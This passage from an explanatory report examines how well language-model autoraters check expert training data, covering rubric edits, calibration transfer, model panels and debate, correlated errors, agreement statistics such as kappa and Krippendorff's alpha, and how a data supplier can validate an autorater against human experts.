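In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the wording and layout of rubrics. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded school essays and answers to instructions. The human graders kept their original rubric, while the models used either that one or an edited version.

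For individual criteria such as organisation and word choice, the edited version added background information and three example essays (one strong, one middling and one weak), and used a separate request for each criterion. On one set of essays, these changes raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human graders on all five criteria, for instance from 0.36 to 0.47 for spelling and other conventions. For Llama, the same changes made no clear difference on two criteria and lowered the correlation on three.

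Across all their tests, Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples, extra context and less influence from the order of the criteria tended to raise agreement between autoraters and people. More complex criteria tended to lower it, as did a strict rule for combining scores, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. Agreement was also higher where people agreed more with each other.

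Huynh and colleagues chose a measure of rank agreement because autoraters often compress or shift their scores. Their results therefore show which changes improve how items are ranked, but a supplier who uses a pass mark would also have to check the scores themselves. Including examples with expert scores could plausibly improve both the ranking and the scores, since the examples show the autorater what a 3 or a 5 looks like.

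### Why a correction may fail elsewhere

A correction describes how one autorater's scores relate to one group of experts' scores on one kind of work. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well corrections to stated confidence carry over between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising.

One correction is *temperature scaling*, which makes every confidence level more or less extreme by the same rule. For example, 95% confidence means the odds of being right are 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, giving about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. *Platt scaling* can also move all the estimates up or down to match how often answers are right in a particular subject, which is probably a disadvantage when the next subject is much harder or easier.

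Afrin and Shihab tested eight small autoraters. Platt scaling fitted on one task made the autoraters' confidence estimates worse on another task in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced this to 9%. Each task had only 40 items, so these rates are rough. Platt scaling also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates worse on average when fitted on another task, but improved them when fitted on 16 answers from the new one.

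Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new subject without labelled answers from it. Suppose 25% of the answers are right in one subject and 75% in another, but the autorater's inputs and scores look identical. Any correction made without labels would give the same estimate for both subjects, so it would be at least 25 percentage points off in one.

A better confidence estimate can still lead to worse decisions if the cut-off stays the same. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on several tasks together and applied it to another, the share of answers above a 50% cut-off fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss from the resulting decisions rose by more than 40%.

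Changing the model can make a score correction as inaccurate as changing the subject can. The twelve autoraters that marked the Brazilian essays differed in severity by up to 219 points, so a correction fitted to one could be badly wrong for another. A new version of the same model may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one. A supplier can check for these shifts by keeping some expert-scored items from each subject and having the autorater rescore them whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes.

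## Combining several models by vote, panel or debate

Combining several verdicts might help when an autorater has the answer wrong, whereas correcting its scores does not. There are three common ways to combine them. With *repeated runs*, one model checks the same item several times and the most common verdict is used. In a *panel*, different models vote. In a *debate*, the models also read and answer each other's arguments before they vote or another model decides.

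Repeated runs mainly remove random slips. Suppose a model takes the wrong logarithm in one out of five attempts at the infusion problem and gets 10 hours, but otherwise gets the correct answer of 23 hours. A majority vote among nine attempts then gives 23 hours 98% of the time. If the model makes the mistake in four out of five attempts, the same vote gives 10 hours 98% of the time. A panel of different models could still correct that mistake if most of them don't share it.

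The result also depends on how many models must object before the supplier flags an item. Take three autoraters like the one in the first section, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 30%, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated:

| The supplier flags an item if | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Precision if 9% of items are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only autorater objects | 80% | 30% | 21% |
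| At least one of three objects | 99% | 66% | 13% |
| At least two of three object | 90% | 22% | 29% |
| All three object | 51% | 3% | 65% |

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only if every member accepts it, the rule in the second row. This rule suits a supplier who cares most about keeping errors out and has the capacity to recheck many wrongly rejected items.

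### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

In practice, models' mistakes are related, probably because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how this affects two models that check the same claims. For wrong items, their formula becomes:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

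Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of wrong items that each model misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. *r* is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss the same items. If each model misses 20% of the wrong items, the share that both miss is 4% when *r* is 0 and 10.4% when *r* is 0.4.

For larger panels, a formula from survey statistics gives the *effective number of votes*, where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

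effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent votes (5 ÷ 3.4). Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

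All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of the wrong verdicts may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.0 effective votes on a second task with fixed answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

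The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 91% for the best one. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

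These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model. A supplier without expert-checked items can't do that, and a panel at least protects it from choosing a bad one. Panels also sometimes beat every member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 autorater set-ups was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each set-up. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models compared answers with a reference answer. Their majority matched human verdicts on 96.0% of items, against 92.5% for the best single model. With a trusted reference, which an expert's unchecked item lacks, the remaining mistakes probably come more from differences in leniency, which a vote can average out, than from gaps in knowledge that the models share.

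### Does mixing model families help?

The usual advice is to build a panel from different developers' models. This dilutes self-preference but reduces shared errors less. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read verdicts from the activations of 15 open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered more than differences in family. In Kohli's study, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

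Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better on very hard questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse panels with equally capable ordinary ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more undecided. That is a reasonable trade for a supplier, who can pass undecided items to a specialist.

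Repeated runs of one model are the most likely to share errors, because every run starts from the same knowledge. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B answer medical exam questions eight times each. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, all eight runs agreed immediately on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B is small and was close to guessing on MedXpertQA, but a frontier model may also be close to guessing on the hardest expert items.

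Wang and colleagues also tested unanimous answers by searching for documents that supported other answers, showing these to the model and asking again. Depending on the test, the model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore some evidence that the original was wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

### Solve-then-Debate

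Unlike a vote, a debate is meant to let one good argument overturn a mistaken majority. The best-known commercial example is Scale's autorater for expert data. Two models each solve the problem without seeing the expert's answer. If their answers differ from each other or from the expert's, they debate over several rounds. A third model then judges whether the expert's answer and reasoning are correct.

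Scale tested two debate setups. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 debated and OpenAI's o3 was the judge. The other used two smaller open models as debaters and a judge with 8 billion parameters. The baseline for each was a single call to one reasoning model, with the largest reasoning budget it allowed.

The commercial models checked answers to text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam and to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Both sets come with correct answers, so Scale had leading models write plausible wrong answers with accompanying solutions. The open models checked answers to a private set of more than 500 problems at a similar level, in which the errors were real mistakes by contributors with PhDs. Final human reviewers had labelled the answers in this set as right or wrong. Half of the answers in every set were wrong.

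On its most advanced dataset, Scale reports a catch rate of 82% with debate and 23% with a single model. The false-flag rate also rose, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. The catch rate rose more for the open models (up to 67 points) than for the commercial ones (up to 35), perhaps because weaker models benefit more from each other.

The debate system was better than the single model at telling wrong items from correct ones. To go from catching 23% of errors to catching 82% by flagging extra items at random, the single model would have had to flag 77% of the items it had passed, and its false-flag rate would probably have risen by about 60 points or more. But the number of extra false flags per extra error caught depends on how many items are wrong. Among 1,000 items of which half are wrong, the debate system catches 295 more errors and raises 145 more false flags, or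 about one false flag for every two errors. If 9% are wrong, it catches 53 more errors and raises 264 more false flags, or about five for every error.

The test also can't show that the debate itself made the difference, because the system also used more models and more calls than the single model, and solved each problem blind. A simple vote between blind answers might have caught many of the same errors, but Scale did not include one as a baseline. Scale was also reporting on its own product, using models from 2025, and the errors that models wrote for the public sets may differ from those a specialist would make.

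Scale reports that the share of items flagged at final review fell from 9% to 1% in production, but it reports no control group, so easier problems or more careful contributors could explain part of the drop. The 82% catch rate measured in testing is also too low to explain the whole drop. If 9% of items are wrong, it leaves about 1.6% wrong even if experts correct every flagged error. The rest of the drop could come from better detection in production or less careful final reviews.

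### Debate against equal spending

Later studies gave debate and voting the same number of attempts. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open models. In the debates, three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. That makes nine answers, so the comparison was a majority vote among nine independent attempts. The table shows average accuracy:

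| Test | One attempt | Debate | Vote among nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single attempt but not the vote, and it processed 3.4 times as much text because the models reread each other's answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of three different models scored about one point lower when they debated than when Ferreira and colleagues counted their votes.

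*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found debate only slightly better than voting on average. A single model is sometimes enough. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single Qwen model told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on hard knowledge questions, using about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. Debate among copies of the same model scored 60.7% and used about 17,400 tokens per question.

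The models in these experiments answered questions, which isn't quite the same as checking someone else's work. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models instead graded answers against a correct reference. A vote among three good judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best judge alone, and debate lowered accuracy in every set-up tested.

The most favourable result comes from a task much like checking expert mathematics. *VeRA* (2026) reports an experiment with 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, of which 137 were wrong. Five copies of GPT-5.2 checked each answer without a reference. Each had a different job, such as solving the problem independently, testing boundary cases or checking whether a theorem applied. They debated for up to five rounds, and the system accepted an answer only if at least three of them found positive evidence for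 it. These are the averages over three runs, converted to the rates used here:

| System | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.2 judge | 82% | 48% |
| Five-role debate | 98% | 36% |

Unlike Scale's system, this one caught more errors while raising fewer false flags. However, it made up to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge made one call at a low reasoning setting. In *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, Sun, Xu and colleagues describe the same results and try to separate the causes. After accounting for repeated checking, they attribute most of the remaining reduction in wrongly accepted answers to giving the models different roles and requiring positive evidence. A supplier could do both without having the models argue.

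A debate can also work with a single critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

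In these pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These differences plausibly explain the result, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

The update *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that one judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect that judges were often just approving what the critic said. In the infusion problem, a confident critic that defended the common logarithm could be worse than no critic.

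### When autoraters agree with each other but not with people

On questions of quality, a panel can also agree on a standard that experts don't share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two models, two people, or a model and a person:

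| Criterion | Two models | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. Someone who looked only at agreement between the models would have thought the panel was as reliable as the human raters.

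The third criterion was the only one with a verifiable answer, such as whether the text met a stated constraint. On this criterion, agreement between models and people reached 88% of the human level, and the best single model matched a human rater, as did the average of two models. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such models would fall short of a human rater, though only narrowly for invented content. The favourable result rests on one criterion, but it held in all three subject areas tested. It suggests that a panel is safer for checking whether a legal memo cites the required section than for judging whether its argument is persuasive.

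*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics tutoring. Three models that diagnosed students' difficulties agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60.

Models on a panel can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into separate clauses and had five models from three developers apply them. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the panel disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. On news summaries, agreement among the models rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the models' agreement with expert ratings did not measurably change.

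As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other clauses. This barely affected agreement among the autoraters. Their agreement with experts was slightly higher than after the targeted edits, though that difference could be due to chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

A model that clarifies an ambiguous rubric may choose a reading the expert didn't mean. For example, if the panel splits over how much working a solution must show to meet the criterion "explains how the time was calculated", the editing model might change the criterion to require a full derivation. The panel would then agree, but it would reject short solutions that the pharmacologist who wrote the rubric would have accepted.

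### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which any member dissented, four times the rate on unanimous ones. These disputed items contained about 90% of the panel's errors, but they made up 68% of all items, so sending every one to a specialist would have saved less than a third of the work.

Disagreement between models can also show where a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim suggest using it to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small number of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. In the example above, the panel's split would be a reason for the supplier to ask the pharmacologist how much working a good answer needs.

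Comparing models can also help narrow the choice of autoraters. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened candidate autoraters for a dental training tool by how closely their scores matched those of two commercial models. They treat this as a way to save experts' time before a final comparison with expert grades, which they had not yet done.

Errors that the whole panel shares need a different kind of test. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, exactly one of which must be true. For the infusion problem, these could be "the drug reaches 90% of its final level within 12 hours" and "it takes more than 12 hours". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and the supplier can tell this without knowing the right answer. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims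 that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses consistent errors, such as when both models wrongly accept "within 12 hours" and reject the alternative.

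## Measuring an autorater against human experts

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, so a supplier has to compare an autorater's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same items. How good the autorater looks depends on the statistic used, how well the experts agree with one another, and how many of the items are wrong.

### Why raw agreement misleads when errors are rare

Suppose an expert and an autorater each check the same 100 items and each flag 10, but only 4 of their flags fall on the same items. Both pass 84 items, so their agreement is high, at 88%, even though the autorater missed 6 of the 10 items that the expert flagged.

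Cohen's kappa compares this agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the expert and the autorater had each flagged 10% of the items at random, they would on average have both flagged 1% of the items (0.1 × 0.1) and both passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes chance agreement 82%. They actually agreed on 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. An autorater that never flagged anything would agree with the expert on 90 of the 100 items, two more than this one, but its kappa would be 0.

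*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a case where choosing a checker by raw agreement would mean choosing the one that misses more errors. BLiMP is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should sound grammatical and the other shouldn't. Native speakers didn't support the benchmark's answer for 5.5% of the pairs, which were counted as faulty. A panel of language models agreed with the speakers on 94.9% of all pairs but caught only 11% of the faulty ones. Panels of three other native speakers agreed on 91.9% of all pairs but caught 46% of the faulty ones.

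Kappa has a weakness of its own, which is that it falls as errors become rarer even if the autorater gets no worse. This is what happens to an autorater with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 20%:

| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 9% | 80% | 0.33 | 80% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.06 | 80% |

Kappa can be negative even when raters usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the summaries got the same score.

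*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for such lopsided sets and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives. One of these, PABAK, is twice the agreement minus 1 when there are two possible verdicts. For the 100 items in the example, it would be 0.76, which again hides the missed errors. Where the correct verdicts are known, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a better measure, balanced accuracy, which doesn't change with the base rate. Neither does the closely related *Youden's J*, which is the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. But a supplier can't tell from a single number whether an autorater misses errors or raises false alarms, so it still needs both rates.

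### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so an autorater can't match all of them at once. Their level of agreement is called the *human ceiling*. A kappa of 0.6 between an autorater and an expert is poor if two experts reach 0.95 with each other, but about as good as one could hope for if they reach only 0.6.

Studies with more than two raters often use *Krippendorff's alpha*:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

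Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also works when some raters skipped some items, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The version for numerical scores squares the differences, so if "poor" is 0, "partial" is 0.5 and "good" is 1, a disagreement between "poor" and "good" counts four times as much as one between "poor" and "partial".

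A common mistake is to compare the autorater with the experts' combined verdict, but the experts only with each other. Suppose three experts each get 80% of yes/no verdicts right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, so an autorater that is also right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, agrees with it 74% of the time. The autorater can therefore seem better than the experts when it is only as accurate as each of them.

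*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares an autorater's agreement with the combined verdict of five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts. On three measures, the autorater's kappa with the combined verdict was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. The conclusion that the autorater was about as reliable as an expert probably still holds when it is compared with individual experts instead, because its agreement with them was between 0.66 and 0.88.

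### Replacing an expert with the autorater

A *replacement test* avoids the problem by treating the autorater as one more rater. It checks whether agreement within a group of experts falls when the autorater replaces one of them.

Google ran such a comparison for an agent that answers geographical questions using maps, satellite images and statistics. One question was how easily women in Sierra Leone can reach emergency obstetric care. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, used an autorater that compares the agent's work with a reference plan based on three experts' plans. To validate it, three experts rated 69 attempts as poor, partial or good, without knowing the autorater's score or which model had made the attempt. These are the alphas:

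| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.56 |
| Three experts and the autorater | 0.57 |
| Autorater in place of expert 1 | 0.59 |
| Autorater in place of expert 2 | 0.55 |
| Autorater in place of expert 3 | 0.59 |

Replacing the experts with the autorater changed the average score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the autorater was neither stricter nor more lenient overall. Its scores for single attempts differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.20, but it never gave a high score to an attempt that the experts had scored low, or the reverse.

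The result is encouraging, but 69 attempts are too few for precise figures, and the true alpha among the experts could be from 0.42 to 0.67. Slonim and colleagues chose attempts with low, middling and high autorater scores. Raters agree more easily on such a varied set than on most expert data, where nearly everything is good. The autorater also had a reference plan, which a checker of new expert items usually lacks.

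More formal tests limit how far agreement may fall. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use at least three experts and leave out one at a time. For each item, they check whether the autorater or the omitted expert comes closer to the remaining experts. The autorater "wins" against an expert if it does at least as well across all the items, after an allowance for its lower cost, and the result is statistically significant. Calderon et al. consider using the autorater justified if it wins against at least half of the experts, and they recommend testing it on 50 to 100 items.

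When errors are rare, an autorater that never flags anything could pass the basic version of this test. Suppose that 9 of 100 items are wrong, and that each expert catches 7 of the errors and wrongly flags 4 correct items. Each expert then agrees more closely with the other experts than the autorater does on at most 7 items, the autorater agrees more closely on up to 4, and the rest are ties. The expert's lead is at most 7 percentage points, so an allowance of 10 points would cover it. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for such unbalanced sets.

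Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which makes this failure much less likely. If the experts' mistakes in the example are unrelated, replacing one of the three with the autorater that never flags anything lowers alpha from about 0.45 to 0.20. Their test also works when different experts have labelled different items, which is common in a large workforce. It goes as follows:

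1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the autorater's, and calculate alpha with and without the replacement.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Pass the autorater if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%.

The Earth AI experts' alpha was 0.56, which means disagreement was 0.44. Alpha could fall by a tenth of that, 0.044, to about 0.52. It stayed above that level in all three of Google's swaps, though a formal pass would also depend on how much the results varied between repeats.

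Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The second figure is slightly too high because the researchers chose the prompts and ran the test on the same items. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one dataset and none passing on several others. One dataset also had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

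A pass means the autorater is about as good as a typical member of the group, and the group may not be very good. If the group's alpha is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. No test of this kind can detect a mistake that the experts and the autorater share, such as relying on the same outdated guideline.

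### MKA and LexRubric

On some tasks, experts agree almost completely. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve material such as blueprints and radiographs. The autorater, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the files a model produced and marks each criterion in an expert's rubric as passed or failed. Three experts marked one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. The autorater agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

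Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the human ceiling. Seen the other way, the autorater and an expert disagreed on 3.8% of criteria and two experts on only 0.2%, so the autorater was the odd one out about 19 times as often. Its mistakes were of two kinds:

| Mistake | Share of all criteria | Share of the criteria at risk |
|---|---|---|
| False pass (the experts fail the criterion, the autorater passes it) | 2.4% | 7.1% of those the experts failed |
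| False fail (the experts pass it, the autorater fails it) | 1.4% | 2.1% of those the experts passed |

Many false passes happened because the autorater was too lenient, for example when a deliverable mentioned the right value somewhere but gave a different one as its answer. False fails often happened because the autorater required exact wording that the experts didn't need. The split between false passes and false fails is close to what Laddha and colleagues found for their three best small autoraters, where 60% to 65% of mistakes were false passes.

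The right-hand column is more useful to a data supplier because it amounts to a catch rate of 93% and a false-flag rate of 2%. If 9% of items were wrong, about 81% of this autorater's flags would be correct, and if 1% were wrong, about 31% would be. But these rates are close to a best case, because MKA's criteria state the expected value and the autorater only has to look for it. Checking an expert's item is harder, because the autorater has to determine whether the expected value is right.

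Agreement was much lower on legal criteria. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,337 yes/no criteria that experts wrote for 649 questions about Chinese law. Three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the autorater, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on only 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589, although each criterion was meant to be objective and to test only one thing.

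LexRubric used a much smaller autorater than MKA, so the contrast between them doesn't show that law is harder to check. LexRubric's main comparison also doesn't report how well legal experts agree with each other. The autorater is doing about as well as it can if two experts would agree at 0.6, but it is making many mistakes of its own if they would agree at 0.9.

LexRubric's autorater did better at ranking the models, ordering pairs of them the same way as an expert 90% of the time. Errors on single criteria partly cancel out when a model's score combines hundreds of criteria. They cancel out much less when a supplier has to accept or reject one item, so the item-level figure is the relevant one for suppliers.

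The expert scoring for this validation cost about $221, while writing the answers and rubrics had cost about $154,000. Checking an expert's item from scratch takes longer than applying a finished rubric, but a validation study should still cost far less than producing the data.

### When the experts disagree

A disagreement between experts may come from a slip, an ambiguous question or a contested standard. Experts can usually settle a slip by discussing it. In the other two cases, a majority vote produces a single label but hides that another answer was reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that the way researchers collect and combine such ratings can distort the validation of an autorater. One option is to let experts mark every verdict they would accept and count the autorater as right if it gives any of them.

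Slonim and colleagues found that the three experts' methods were incompatible for four of the Earth AI questions. On a question about water quality, two relied on satellite images and the third accepted only measurements taken at the water intakes. The team kept both approaches in its reference plans and had the autorater score each attempt against the closer one.

It also helps to report results separately by how much the experts agreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combined labels often made autoraters seem to match or outperform people when the human raters were divided. Suppose three experts are unanimous on 160 of 200 items and split on 40. If the autorater disagrees with them on one of the 160, it is probably wrong. On the other 40, its agreement with the majority may be little better than chance, and a different answer may be defensible.

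When an autorater disagrees with the experts' label, the autorater is sometimes right. In an example from *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the researchers had tried to lead a model into making a false claim. The model avoided that claim but made a different mistake. An autorater flagged the answer, but the flag counted as a false alarm under the answer key. Experts should therefore recheck disagreements, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the autorater. They should also recheck some items on which everyone agreed. If they review only the disagreements, corrected labels can only improve the autorater's score, and errors that both sides missed stay in the data.

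### Running a validation study

A supplier of pharmacology, mathematics and law items could validate an autorater like this:

1. Draw items at random from ordinary production, before the autorater has filtered them.
2. Have at least two experts check each item without seeing the autorater's verdict, each other's verdicts or the writer's name.
3. Settle the labels, and mark ambiguous and contested items as such.
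4. Run the autorater with the same model, prompt and tools as in production.
5. Add a separate set of items with planted errors.
6. Calculate the catch rate and false-flag rate for each subject, with margins of error.
7. After launch, keep sending experts a random sample of the items that the autorater passes.

Blind labels matter because an expert who has seen the autorater's verdict may go along with it, which would raise agreement and make the autorater look better than it is. Running the autorater repeatedly can't replace expert labels, because its verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that an autorater which always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly consistent.

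Someone should read the raw verdicts before calculating anything. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) noticed that their autorater had apparently marked 190 answers "correct" and none "incorrect", although they had read wrong answers themselves. Their program was searching each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". In a data pipeline, the same bug would pass every item the autorater judged incorrect.

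Planted errors are useful because natural errors are scarce and because planted ones show which kinds a checker misses. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, and fixed rules caught 71%. The judges and rules together caught 97%.

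But planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the same autorater scored 0.939 on errors that researchers had planted in clinical notes and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. Each constructed note had one planted error, while real notes often have several problems. When the researchers looked for omissions in real notes, the autorater detected more of them but also raised many more false alarms. The catch rate on planted errors therefore poorly predicts the rate in production. A supplier can make the planted set more realistic by reusing its own experts' mistakes, such as the pharmacologist's wrong logarithm.

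An average over all subjects can hide a subject in which the autorater is nearly useless. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Youden's J, which is 0 when the autorater flags right and wrong answers equally often, was 0.64 in mathematics but only 0.18 in biology.

Reviewers busy with flagged items can easily skip random checks of passed items, but without these checks a supplier can't tell how many errors the autorater missed. Suppose an autorater flags 300 of 1,000 items and experts confirm that 133 of these are wrong. The supplier now knows that 44% of the flags were correct, but the other 700 items could still contain hundreds of errors. If experts check 100 of those at random and find 5 wrong, the 700 probably contain about 35 errors, which would mean the autorater caught about 133 of 168 errors,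 a catch rate of 79%. With only 100 checks, the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 15 to 78, so the catch rate could be between 63% and 90%.

### How many errors the sample contains

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of wrong items in the sample, not the total number. If experts check 200 items and find 18 errors, of which the autorater caught 14, the catch rate is 78%. But the 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 91%, so the autorater may miss almost half of all errors or fewer than one in ten. The false-flag rate is much more precise because the sample contains 182 sound items. If the autorater flagged 36 of them, the rate is 20%, with an interval of about 15% to 26%.

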